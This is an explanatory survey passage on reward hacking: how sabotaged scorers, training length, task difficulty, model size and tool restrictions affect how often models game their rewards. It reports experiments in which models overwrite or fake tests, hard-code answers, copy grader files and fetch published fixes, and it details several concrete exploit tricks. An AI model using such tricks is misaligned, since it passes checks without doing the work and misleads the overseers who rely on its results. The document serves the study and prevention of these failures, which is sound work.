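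Suppose a developer samples 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and lets such a scorer choose one. Let W be the weak judge's rating and X the solution's true quality, both normally distributed with standard deviation one and a correlation of 0.5. The scorer chooses the solution with the highest value of

(1 − ε)W − εX

so a larger ε means more sabotage. The table shows how far above average the chosen solution is on each measure.

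| Sabotage (ε) | Weak judge's rating | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.49 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 2.43 | 0.70 |
| 0.33 | 2.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 |

At ε = 0.2, the scorer removes 44% of the true improvement while lowering the weak judge's rating by only 3%. Among 100 solutions, several have nearly the same high rating, so the scorer can choose the worst of them and barely lower the rating. A developer who watched only the weak judge's ratings would probably not notice the loss.

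Whether fewer samples would help depends on how strong the sabotage is. With ε = 0.5, cutting the samples from 100 to four raises true quality from 1.25 below average to 0.51 below. With ε = 0.2, the same cut lowers true quality from 0.70 above average to 0.29 above, because even the sabotaged choice is better than average.

The bound on expected harm still applies because it requires no assumptions about the scorer. Even a fully adversarial scorer choosing among four samples can cause at most four times the reference policy's expected harm. The bound offers much less protection if the model writing the solutions is also adversarial, because harmful outputs may then be common before selection.

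## Does less reinforcement learning mean less reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning can make a rare exploit common, so one way to limit optimisation is to train for fewer steps. Stopping before an exploit spreads avoids the problem, but exploits have taken over after 25 steps in some experiments and after thousands in others, and many models never developed one. The number of steps often mattered less than how rarely a model earned reward without cheating and which examples it had seen earlier in training.

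### Early stopping in small environments

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often true reward falls as optimisation gets stronger. They used grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states, all small enough to solve by direct calculation. They set the optimisation pressure by controlling how random the policy had to be, not by counting training steps. To do this, they either added a bonus for randomness, with weight α, to the proxy reward, or gave each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the most proxy reward the agent can expect after taking that action. With a large α the agent acts almost at random, and as α approaches zero it always takes the action that is best for the proxy.

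For each environment, the researchers drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two into ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. True reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting cases. In the rest, the strongest optimisation also gave the highest true reward. The drops were mostly small. In follow-up tests on random environments, they averaged no more than about 3% of the gap between the worst and best policies, counting cases without a drop as zero. Drops were larger and began earlier when the proxy was further from the true reward, and were smaller for agents that gave less weight to future rewards. The number of states made no significant difference.

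The 19.3% rate is for randomly drawn rewards. A carefully chosen proxy might do better, and one with a loophole that earns a lot of reward might do much worse.

Karwowski and colleagues also give a geometric explanation of why true reward turns downwards:

1. The occupancy measure has one number for each combination of state and action, so each policy is a point in a space with many dimensions.
2. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, which is a solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that never act at random.
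3. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the occupancy numbers, as in Skalse and colleagues' proof. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and the angle between two directions shows how much the rewards disagree.
4. Optimisation starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, true reward rises as well.
5. Eventually the path reaches a face. It can't go through, so it turns and follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. That new direction may lower the true reward. The path turns again at each further face, and the proxy rises more slowly after every turn.

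Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the proxy points straight up and the path meets a ceiling that slopes up to the left at 20 degrees. The path then follows the ceiling to the left. The table shows how fast each reward changes per unit of distance.

| Reward | Before the ceiling | Along the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| True reward, if it points 30° right of the proxy | 0.87 | −0.17 |
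| True reward, if it points 30° left of the proxy | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Before the ceiling, the harmful and harmless cases are indistinguishable. A developer who knows only that the true reward is within 30 degrees of the proxy can't tell which side of the proxy it is on.

The stopping rule protects against the worse possibility. If θ is the largest angle the developer considers possible, training should stop as soon as

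(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (gain per unit distance in the proxy's own direction)

In the example, the proxy's rate of gain falls from 1 to 0.34 at the ceiling, which is below sin 30° (0.5), so training stops there. The rule works because once the path has turned more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction, following it further lowers at least one of the true rewards the developer considers possible. Stopping there gives the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path, provided the proxy's rate of gain keeps falling, as it does when the path always takes the steepest route.

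The rule eliminated the drop in every case, but it was expensive. These are the figures for the method with the randomness bonus:

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% |
| Grid with one penalty-free route | 41% | 36% |
| Grid beside a cliff | 44% | 44% |

In about four-fifths of cases, true reward would not have dropped if training had continued, and in many of these, stopping early gave up reward. Where there was a drop, the researchers' fitted trend implies that stopping produced a net gain only if the drop exceeded about a fifth of the full range of reward. The rule suits tasks where a fall in true reward would be disastrous and a mediocre result would be acceptable.

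The method also needs a reliable value for θ. If the real angle is larger than the developer assumed, the policy can end up as bad as one trained with no limit. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which again requires an independent measure of quality. The calculation also requires occupancy measures, which are hard to compute for a language model.

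### When exploits appear in language models

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which both the proxy reward and the true reward are easy to measure exactly. A model must combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, for example using 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is whether the test passes, and the true reward is whether the expression solves the original problem.

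The researchers trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on this task. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. For example, when Qwen2.5-3B could not reach 57, it changed the target to 175, which it could reach. The other six got better at the arithmetic, despite having the same loophole and amount of training.

The results changed when the models first learned to imitate worked examples. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 15,600 of these, and the researchers kept every example that passed the test, as developers often do. About 1.2% of them, or fewer than 200, passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning, the models' hacking rates were still near zero. During the reinforcement learning that followed, most of the previously honest models began to exploit the test within about 100 steps. Hacking rates peaked at 80–90% for Qwen2.5-7B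 and Qwen3-8B, but stayed below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B and near zero for Llama-3.1-8B.

Another experiment varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed total of 2,000. Hacking began sooner when the share was larger. For Llama-3.2-3B, the hacking rate eventually reached about 80% with shares of 5%, 10% and 20%, so the share affected only the timing. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at 45–52% with the larger ones.

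Less reinforcement learning would have helped the models that had seen cheating. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, true reward fell as hacking spread, so stopping in time would have kept a better model. Reinforcement learning also made cheating more common on other tasks. Among Qwen3-8B's solutions to HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the share of those passing the visible tests that involved cheating rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning.

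But removing the cheating examples worked better than any cut in training could have. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them for Qwen2.5-7B and then ran the same amount of reinforcement learning with the same loophole, hacking stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried.

Exploits can also appear without any such examples, and very quickly. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that runs the tests. Both models went through the same three phases in all five repetitions:

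- In roughly the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the tests but still included real checks, which the model's own program then failed.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly wrote honest solutions, but few of these were correct.
- After about step 25, the models replaced the checks with print statements that always passed, and this soon dominated training.

A developer who monitored only tampering would have seen it decline between steps 10 and 25 and might have concluded that training was fixing the problem. Stopping at step 25 would have avoided the successful exploit, but the model would have learned very little.

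At the other extreme, a fault can stay rare for a very long time. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics with a reward for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. The training scorer checked only that the tags were present, whereas the final evaluation accepted just one set of them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of answers that broke the stricter rule grew like this:

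| Training steps | 100 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format errors | 0.1% | 2.8% | 6.9% | 46.6% |

The model had started to split its reasoning into several tagged blocks, despite a KL penalty in training. It is unclear when this began, because another experiment in the paper gives an error rate of only 0.1% at step 2,000. It is also a borderline case of reward hacking, since the answers that the paper prints are correct and the extra tags apparently earned no extra reward. The policy seems to have drifted in a way that did not affect the proxy. A developer who stopped at step 2,000 would have avoided nearly all of the damage without knowing about the flaw.

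The paper's namesake method keeps the amount of training the same but adds a separate output layer, which generates varied attempts during training and which developers discard afterwards. When the researchers planted the repeated tags in 10 steps of training, the error rate rose to 0.9% over the next 100 steps under ordinary training but stayed at zero with the extra layer. The difference is small and based on 100 test questions, but it suggests that the training algorithm matters as well as the number of steps.

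*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports an even later change, in a Qwen3 model learning to predict which of two research ideas was better. Near step 24,000, its answers became very long and its reward collapsed. The model then stopped reasoning and gave only its verdict, which shortened its answers to nine tokens, and the reward recovered. The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking. But if the verdicts were as accurate as before, it counts as hacking only if the developers also wanted the reasoning.

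Step counts are not directly comparable across studies, which differ in how many answers each step uses and how far each update moves the model. Even so, one exploit spreads at step 25 and another fault does so after step 2,000, so no single limit could be safe for every run. Developers need a signal from the run itself. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested this with Llama2-7B, stopping training when an automatic detector found signs of hacking. According to GPT-4's judgements on two sets of prompts, the resulting model was much better than one trained to the end with the same reward model, and also better than one trained with a KL penalty. The paper attributes the advantage over the KL penalty to the fact that the penalty restricts the policy throughout training, while a stopping rule leaves it unrestricted until signs of hacking appear. Stopping this way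 works only for exploits that the detector can recognise.

### The argument for easier training

*We need to RL less*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that recent models hack because developers apply too much optimisation pressure. The post cites incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations' systems while working on evaluation tasks. It attributes the hacking to the difficulty of the training tasks. Developers gain the most capability from tasks at the "edge of competence", which a model will probably fail on one attempt but pass at least once in 64 attempts.

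The post combines this with a finding, which it attributes to Anthropic, that when a model works for a long time on a task that seems impossible, an internal state resembling desperation becomes active and makes shortcuts more likely. A model that trains mainly on tasks it fails would therefore spend much of its training in that state. The post also argues that a model working at its limit has no spare capacity for anything the scorer doesn't reward. It proposes using tasks that a model passes about once in four attempts, and accepting slightly lower capability.

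There is more evidence for reducing reward hacking by making reinforcement learning tasks easier than by doing less reinforcement learning. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the tests. They compared training sets of the same size but different difficulty, with ten runs on each. On the hard set, which the model solved 20% of the time before training, it ended up hacking in all ten runs. On the easy set, which it solved 49% of the time before training, it ended up hacking in six. Hacking also began about 70 steps later with the easy set.

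The difference between ten runs and six could be partly luck, but the delay was statistically significant. The models trained on easier problems also scored about 4 percentage points higher on a common set of test problems with the loophole closed. In this environment, training on easier problems did not reduce capability, probably because the models spent less of their training learning to exploit the loophole.

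Wong and colleagues then continued the easy runs from 400 steps to 800, and hacking rates barely changed. This is evidence against the view that hacking depends mainly on the amount of training. At least on this scale, the absence of hacking in some runs at step 400 was not just due to too little training.

When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, hacked anyway. They then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models began to hack. Because the problems stayed the same, this is the most direct evidence that scarce reward for honest solutions drives hacking.

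The training algorithm offers a simpler explanation than desperation. These studies used GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces each attempt according to how far its reward is above the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that one of 16 attempts uses an exploit, and that every success, honest or not, earns the same reward. The push towards the exploit then depends on how many attempts succeed:

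| Successes out of 16, including the exploit | Push towards the exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.6 |

An exploit that is the only successful attempt gets almost four times the reinforcement it would get as one of eight successes. An honest solution that is the only success gets the same reinforcement. This helps explain why very hard tasks are so useful for training, but it also makes them dangerous if they contain a loophole.

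The post's recommendation to use tasks that a model passes about a quarter of the time looks too weak. The hard set in Wong and colleagues' experiment had a pass rate close to that, at 20%, and the model hacked in every run. At a pass rate of 49%, it still hacked in more than half of the runs. None of these experiments compared such tasks with ones that a model passes only once in 64 attempts, so choosing easier tasks could have a larger effect at the difficulty the post warns about.

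Most of the comments on the post were about what would be lost by using less reinforcement learning. One commenter described asking Anthropic's Fable model how a video game mechanic worked. Nobody had documented it online, so the model found and read 84 megabytes of the game's decompiled source code and worked out the answer. The commenter doubted that anyone would give up a model that persistent.

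Another commenter pointed out that using easier tasks doesn't have to mean less training in total. Suppose an easy task adds a tenth as much capability as a hard one but only a hundredth as much misalignment. A developer could then train on ten times as many easy tasks and reach the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment. These ratios are invented, and the commenter asked whether anyone had measured the real ones. If the real ratios are similar, the safer approach would be to do more reinforcement learning, on easier tasks.

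The best reply to the post is that developers can remove the causes of hacking without cutting back on training. Six of the eight models in Countdown-Code went through reinforcement learning with an open loophole and did not start hacking, and removing fewer than 200 bad examples prevented hacking in a seventh training run. The post itself recommends catching hacks during training, closing loopholes and checking that tasks are solvable. These fixes let developers keep using difficult tasks, but they depend on someone finding the problem. Easier tasks offer some protection against loopholes that nobody has found, which is a good reason to use them where the loss of capability is small.

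### Does a weaker optimiser hack less?

Developers can also replace reinforcement learning with a weaker optimiser. Biddulph and Carroll compared reinforcement learning with GEPA, a prompt optimiser that doesn't change the model's weights. One model attempts a batch of tasks under a set of instructions. A stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions. If the new instructions earn more reward on the same batch, GEPA keeps them for further testing. It then repeats the process.

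The researchers used Qwen3-30B-A3B and built three tasks with flawed rewards. In a multiple-choice quiz, half the questions hinted at a wrong answer, and the scorer rewarded only the hinted answer. In a chat setting, the scorer rewarded agreement with delusional beliefs, but only for users who trusted AI uncritically. In a word puzzle, the model had to criticise its own solution, and honest criticism tended to lower the judge's score.

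Reinforcement learning was the stronger optimiser. In two of the three settings, no prompt fully matched its proxy reward, though reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many calls to the task model. Yet the optimised prompts also generally increased hacking and lowered true reward. A much weaker optimiser can still find an exploit as simple as copying a hint.

These results don't show how much reward hacking prompt optimisation produces when nobody encourages it. The models that rewrote the prompts seemed to avoid proposing exploits, so in most runs the researchers told them to look for some. Without that instruction the models might hack less, but this could be due to their safety training, in which case a stronger optimiser with the same training might also hack less.

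The clearer advantage of prompts is that people can find the instructions for a hack and delete them. In these experiments, deleting them lowered proxy reward but raised true reward. Among models that hacked often, the optimised prompts also described the exploit more consistently than the written reasoning of the models trained by reinforcement learning did. Someone who finds an exploit in trained weights has no such instructions to delete and usually has to retrain the model.

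This advantage has limits too. A prompt might not mention a bad habit that the model already had, because the model does it without being told to. In rare cases, a prompt caused hacking without stating the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll also chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning. For more complicated ones, such as tampering with a test suite, they expect a trained model's written reasoning to be about as revealing as a prompt.

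## Do smaller models, coarser actions or fewer tools reduce reward hacking?

Developers can give a system a smaller network, coarser actions or less access to its environment, rather than optimising the proxy less. These limits can rule out legitimate solutions as well as exploits. In early simulations, less capable agents often earned more true reward. In language models, size has had mixed effects on reward hacking, and removing particular files and permissions has reduced it most reliably.

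### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic test. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained networks of many sizes and measured both proxy and true reward. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

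| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Abrupt fall |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No fall |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Abrupt fall |
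| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No fall |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Gradual fall |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once networks passed a certain size. It fell in only one of the four cases where the proxy gave a goal the wrong weight, but in three of the four where the proxy substituted a different measure.

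The on-ramp jam described earlier is one of the abrupt cases. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp, which raised the proxy, average speed. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 22 metres per second. If it stops, 20 cars travel at 25 and one at zero, for a higher average of 23.8. But stopping increases the average time to travel a kilometre. That time is 45 seconds if the car merges and more than 67 seconds if it waits ten minutes, and it keeps rising the longer the car waits.

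A developer who tried increasingly large networks would have seen proxy reward keep improving, with little warning before true reward dropped. Capping network size would have prevented the jam, but the developer would have had to measure true reward to know where to set the cap.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without the true reward by comparing each policy's action probabilities with those of a smaller, trusted policy. One detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time on a traffic bottleneck task, but 45% of the time on the pandemic task. Random guessing would score 50%. Every detector they tested scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

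Greater capability did no harm in the other four cases and sometimes helped. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so both rewards rose.

The insulin result depends on whose interests the true reward represents. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a fall in true reward because they took the view of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. At their prices, an emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the larger network's treatment still cost more overall. A patient with good insurance would probably prefer that treatment.

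### Coarser actions and poorer information

Pan and colleagues also varied three other capabilities, each in one environment. In the traffic simulation, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount. Coarser rounding raised true reward and left proxy reward about the same. In the pandemic simulation, less testing for infections gave the policy poorer information, but true reward was slightly higher and proxy reward was similar.

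The third capability was training time. With the Riverraid proxy that penalised jerky movement too little, true reward rose and then fell as training continued, even though it had not fallen as the networks got larger. A proxy can therefore fail as one capability increases even if it looked safe as another increased.

### Does size matter in language models?

These networks were tiny by current standards. Few experiments have trained language models of different sizes in the same environment, and they disagree.

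*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking rose sharply with model size among Qwen2.5 models, from 8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. The researchers also probed how well each model understood ways to exploit its evaluator, and the smallest had learned very little. But models that understood an exploit did not always use it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored higher on understanding than the largest Qwen model but hacked only 48% of the time, perhaps because of its safety training.

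*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reward hacking was no rarer in smaller models. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using a weak judge that gave credit for each criterion met on a list. At the first checkpoint, a panel of reference judges rejected about 39% of the newly credited criteria. That share rose by about 25 percentage points during training at all three sizes. The models earned similar rewards from the weak judge, but the panel gave the larger ones higher scores.

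The kind of exploit may explain the difference. A small model may not be able to work out how to trick an evaluation program, but any model that writes plausible medical prose can benefit from a lenient judge.

Khalifa and colleagues report that coding-specialised and larger models were more vulnerable to reward hacking in their experiments. Their evidence is stronger for specialisation than for size, because the three models they compared on HumanEval had 7, 7 and 8 billion parameters. One of their 3-billion-parameter models also cheated without having seen examples, while several larger ones did not.

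*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer a general effect of scale from the hacking rates of different models, since the models also differ in architecture, training and prompting, and often in the tasks used to test them. The same caution applies to most of the evidence on coding agents.

### Why weaker coding agents sometimes hack more

Stronger coding agents do not always hack more. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger agents had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores, though the gap never reached zero. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues gave models 154 hard programming problems in a folder where the models could read and edit the tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked far more than the other models on well-posed problems. Across all developers, Gabor and colleagues found no significant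 trend in hacking by release date.

They also compared three commercial coding agents, and the results varied by kind of problem. The tests for nine problems were faulty, usually because they rejected some correct answers.

| Agent | Well-posed problems solved honestly | Well-posed problems with hard-coded answers | Faulty problems with hard-coded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 77% | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
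| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | 0% | 2 of 9 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 42% | 2.1% | 3 of 9 |

Codex was the best programmer of the three and hard-coded answers most often when the tests were faulty, although nine problems are too few for a reliable ranking. Claude Code also submitted heuristic programs for 21% of the well-posed problems, while Gemini submitted none. These programs handled many cases without solving the problem in general, and Gabor and colleagues do not count them as outright hacking.

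In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found more cheating among stronger models. They changed tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so a program could pass only by violating the instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, still cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set built from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. But newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

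A simple model shows how both trends can arise. Suppose an agent tries to solve each task honestly and looks for an exploit only if it fails. If h is its chance of an honest solution and e its chance of then finding a working exploit, its hacking rate is

(1 − h) · e

More capability raises both h and e, so the rate can go either way. Here are three invented agents, with their hacking rates on three kinds of task:

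| Agent | h | e | Ordinary tasks | Impossible tasks (h = 0) | Tasks with an obvious exploit (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 5% | 90% |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Strong | 95% | 90% | 4.5% | 90% | 5% |

Stronger agents hack more on impossible tasks, where hacking depends only on the ability to find exploits. They hack less when the exploit is obvious, because they rarely need it. On ordinary tasks, agents of middling ability hack the most, so replacing a strong model with a slightly weaker one could increase hacking.

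Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini also found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. This fits the formula if a difficult codebase also makes the exploit harder to find. But the formula doesn't account for how readily a model cheats when it can. Some models stop rather than cheat, and others take shortcuts on tasks they could have solved.

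Gabor and colleagues warn that better models may not hack less overall, because hacking may move to harder tasks. A later benchmark tested this directly.

### Thirteen models with the same tools

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 with the same command line, Python interpreter and file access. The tasks involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing datasets from fragments. Every task could be solved honestly, but agents could also take shortcuts, such as reading the grader's files or inventing the results of a skipped step. The harder versions made the honest solution more difficult by adding data and decoys and tightening the limits on time and memory, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The table shows seven of the models.

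| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Capability explains little of this variation. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had the highest success rates, but one never used an exploit on the standard tasks and the other used one in 11.8% of cases. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate is about 0.26.

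Every model exploited more on the hard tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own, but the pattern across all 13 models is very unlikely to be due to chance. A model with no exploits on an easy benchmark may therefore still hack on harder tasks.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture, pretraining data and size (671 billion parameters), so size can't explain why R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9% and V3's was 0.6%. The difference was similar in all four task families.

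The two models differ in all of their training after pretraining, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference in hacking. V3's developers relied mainly on fine-tuning it to imitate good examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero may hack more because of the reinforcement learning, or because it never had the fine-tuning that might have discouraged hacking. Thaman calls this an observational comparison, and *EvalSafetyGap* calls the evidence suggestive. A cleaner test would be to give copies of one model different amounts of reinforcement learning and keep everything else the same.

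Thaman found the same trend among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, with more exploits from those that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning. These comparisons have even more uncontrolled differences.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, where each step used the results of earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, somewhat more common at three and four, and jumped at five before levelling off. In all four task families, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman thinks this caused the jump, because agents could no longer confirm that their work was right. If so, the hidden check mattered more than the number of steps. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the exploit rates for any single model are rough estimates.

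### Taking away files, tests and tools

Thaman then changed the environment in four ways, first separately and then together:

| Change | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Checks on every step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Protected grader with strict rules for output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the changes cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%. Task success barely changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. The combination did slightly better than it would have if each change had independently stopped the same share of exploits as it did alone, which would have left an exploit rate of 1.3%.

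Reduced file access is the only measure that purely limits the agent, and it removed 37% of the exploits by itself. The step checks and strict output rules mostly repair the scorer. In one log-searching task, o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two tool calls, whereas an honest solution takes about eight. When Thaman removed that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

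Restricting access to tests has a similar effect. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini compared three levels of access on their SWE-bench tasks. When agents could not see the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. With read-only tests, performance on the original tasks recovered and agents could no longer pass by editing the tests. They could still write programs that recognised a particular test, or return objects that counted as equal to anything.

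The value of read-only access therefore depends on how a model cheats. On one set of tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats, so read-only access blocks their main method. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, and read-only access blocks only one of them.

The near-zero result for hidden tests is partly due to the experiment's design. Each altered test required an answer that contradicted the instructions, and an agent is unlikely to give that answer without seeing the test. Hiding a check does not always reduce hacking, as the jump at Thaman's fifth step shows. Agents there could not see the final check, but they could still invent results that the grader might accept.

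Having fewer tools also reduced cheating on the SWE-bench tasks. Agents with only a command line cheated less than agents that also had a Python tool, a text editor and a tool for thinking, with the same 50 turns, but their honest performance was lower too. An agent can already edit any file from a command line, so the extra tools only made cheating easier. Results on the other benchmark, LiveCodeBench, were less clear, and there the setup with more tools also allowed more turns.

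The largest reductions came from giving agents an alternative to cheating and from stricter instructions. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini let agents stop and flag a faulty task for human review, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%. Agents may cheat when they have no acceptable way to report failure, because the alternative is to keep failing.

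In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain of Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reports a test of restrictions on newer models. Many coding benchmarks use old bugs from public projects, so an agent can look up the published fix online or find it in the project's stored history. Jain's team removed the history and blocked most internet access, then reran SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench:

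| Model | Usual setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. But its score fell by only 14 points, which suggests it could have solved most of those bugs without looking up the answer. Some of the fall may have come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

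Lowering a model's reasoning effort reduced reward hacking less reliably. On a second benchmark, the restrictions lowered Opus 4.8's score by 9.1 points at maximum effort, 4.0 at medium and 5.2 at low. The model solved fewer tasks at lower effort even with the restrictions in place.

### What happens to exploits nobody has found?

These restrictions do not reduce optimisation. When tests are read-only, an agent still optimises as hard as before to pass them. It has fewer ways to do so, and some of the remaining ways may be exploits.

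Broader restrictions work better against unknown exploits. If an agent can't see the tests, for example, it can't use any trick that requires knowing their contents, including tricks nobody has thought of. A patch against one trick may not stop others.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, show that one task can have several exploits. They told three strong models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the scoring code, and the models succeeded on 323 (16%). One task, setting up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, had at least three exploits, and blocking any one would leave the others open. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process that looked like the display, or by replacing the program that reports resolutions with one that printed the expected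 answer.

The researchers then automated the patching. One model attacked the scorer and a second patched it, and a patch was accepted only if an honest solution still passed. They repeated this for up to ten rounds, then tested the patched scorer with a stronger attacker. The table shows how often its attacks succeeded.

| Benchmark | Attack | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|---|
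| KernelBench | Published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Attacker's own ideas | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Attacker's own ideas | 39% | 17% |

The first 100 KernelBench tasks, which ask for fast GPU code, share one scorer, so a patch for one task protects the rest. Terminal Bench tasks vary much more, and most of the published exploits that worked before patching still worked afterwards. Patches can also block honest solutions. On KernelBench, they disabled a legitimate way of loading code, and the check missed this because the reference solution didn't use it.

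Keeping the scoring code secret made some exploits much harder to find. On one KernelBench task, an attacker that could read the code slowed down the reference program used for comparison, which made its own program appear 93,862 times faster. Attackers found this trick twice when they could read the code, but never in 49 attempts without that access. Secrecy does not remove the flaw, though, so a more capable attacker could still guess it.

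Unknown exploits are also hard to count. Thaman's software flags runs that match known patterns, so the 0.8% rate in the hardened environment may be too low. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of almost 6%, which is close to the original exploit rate.

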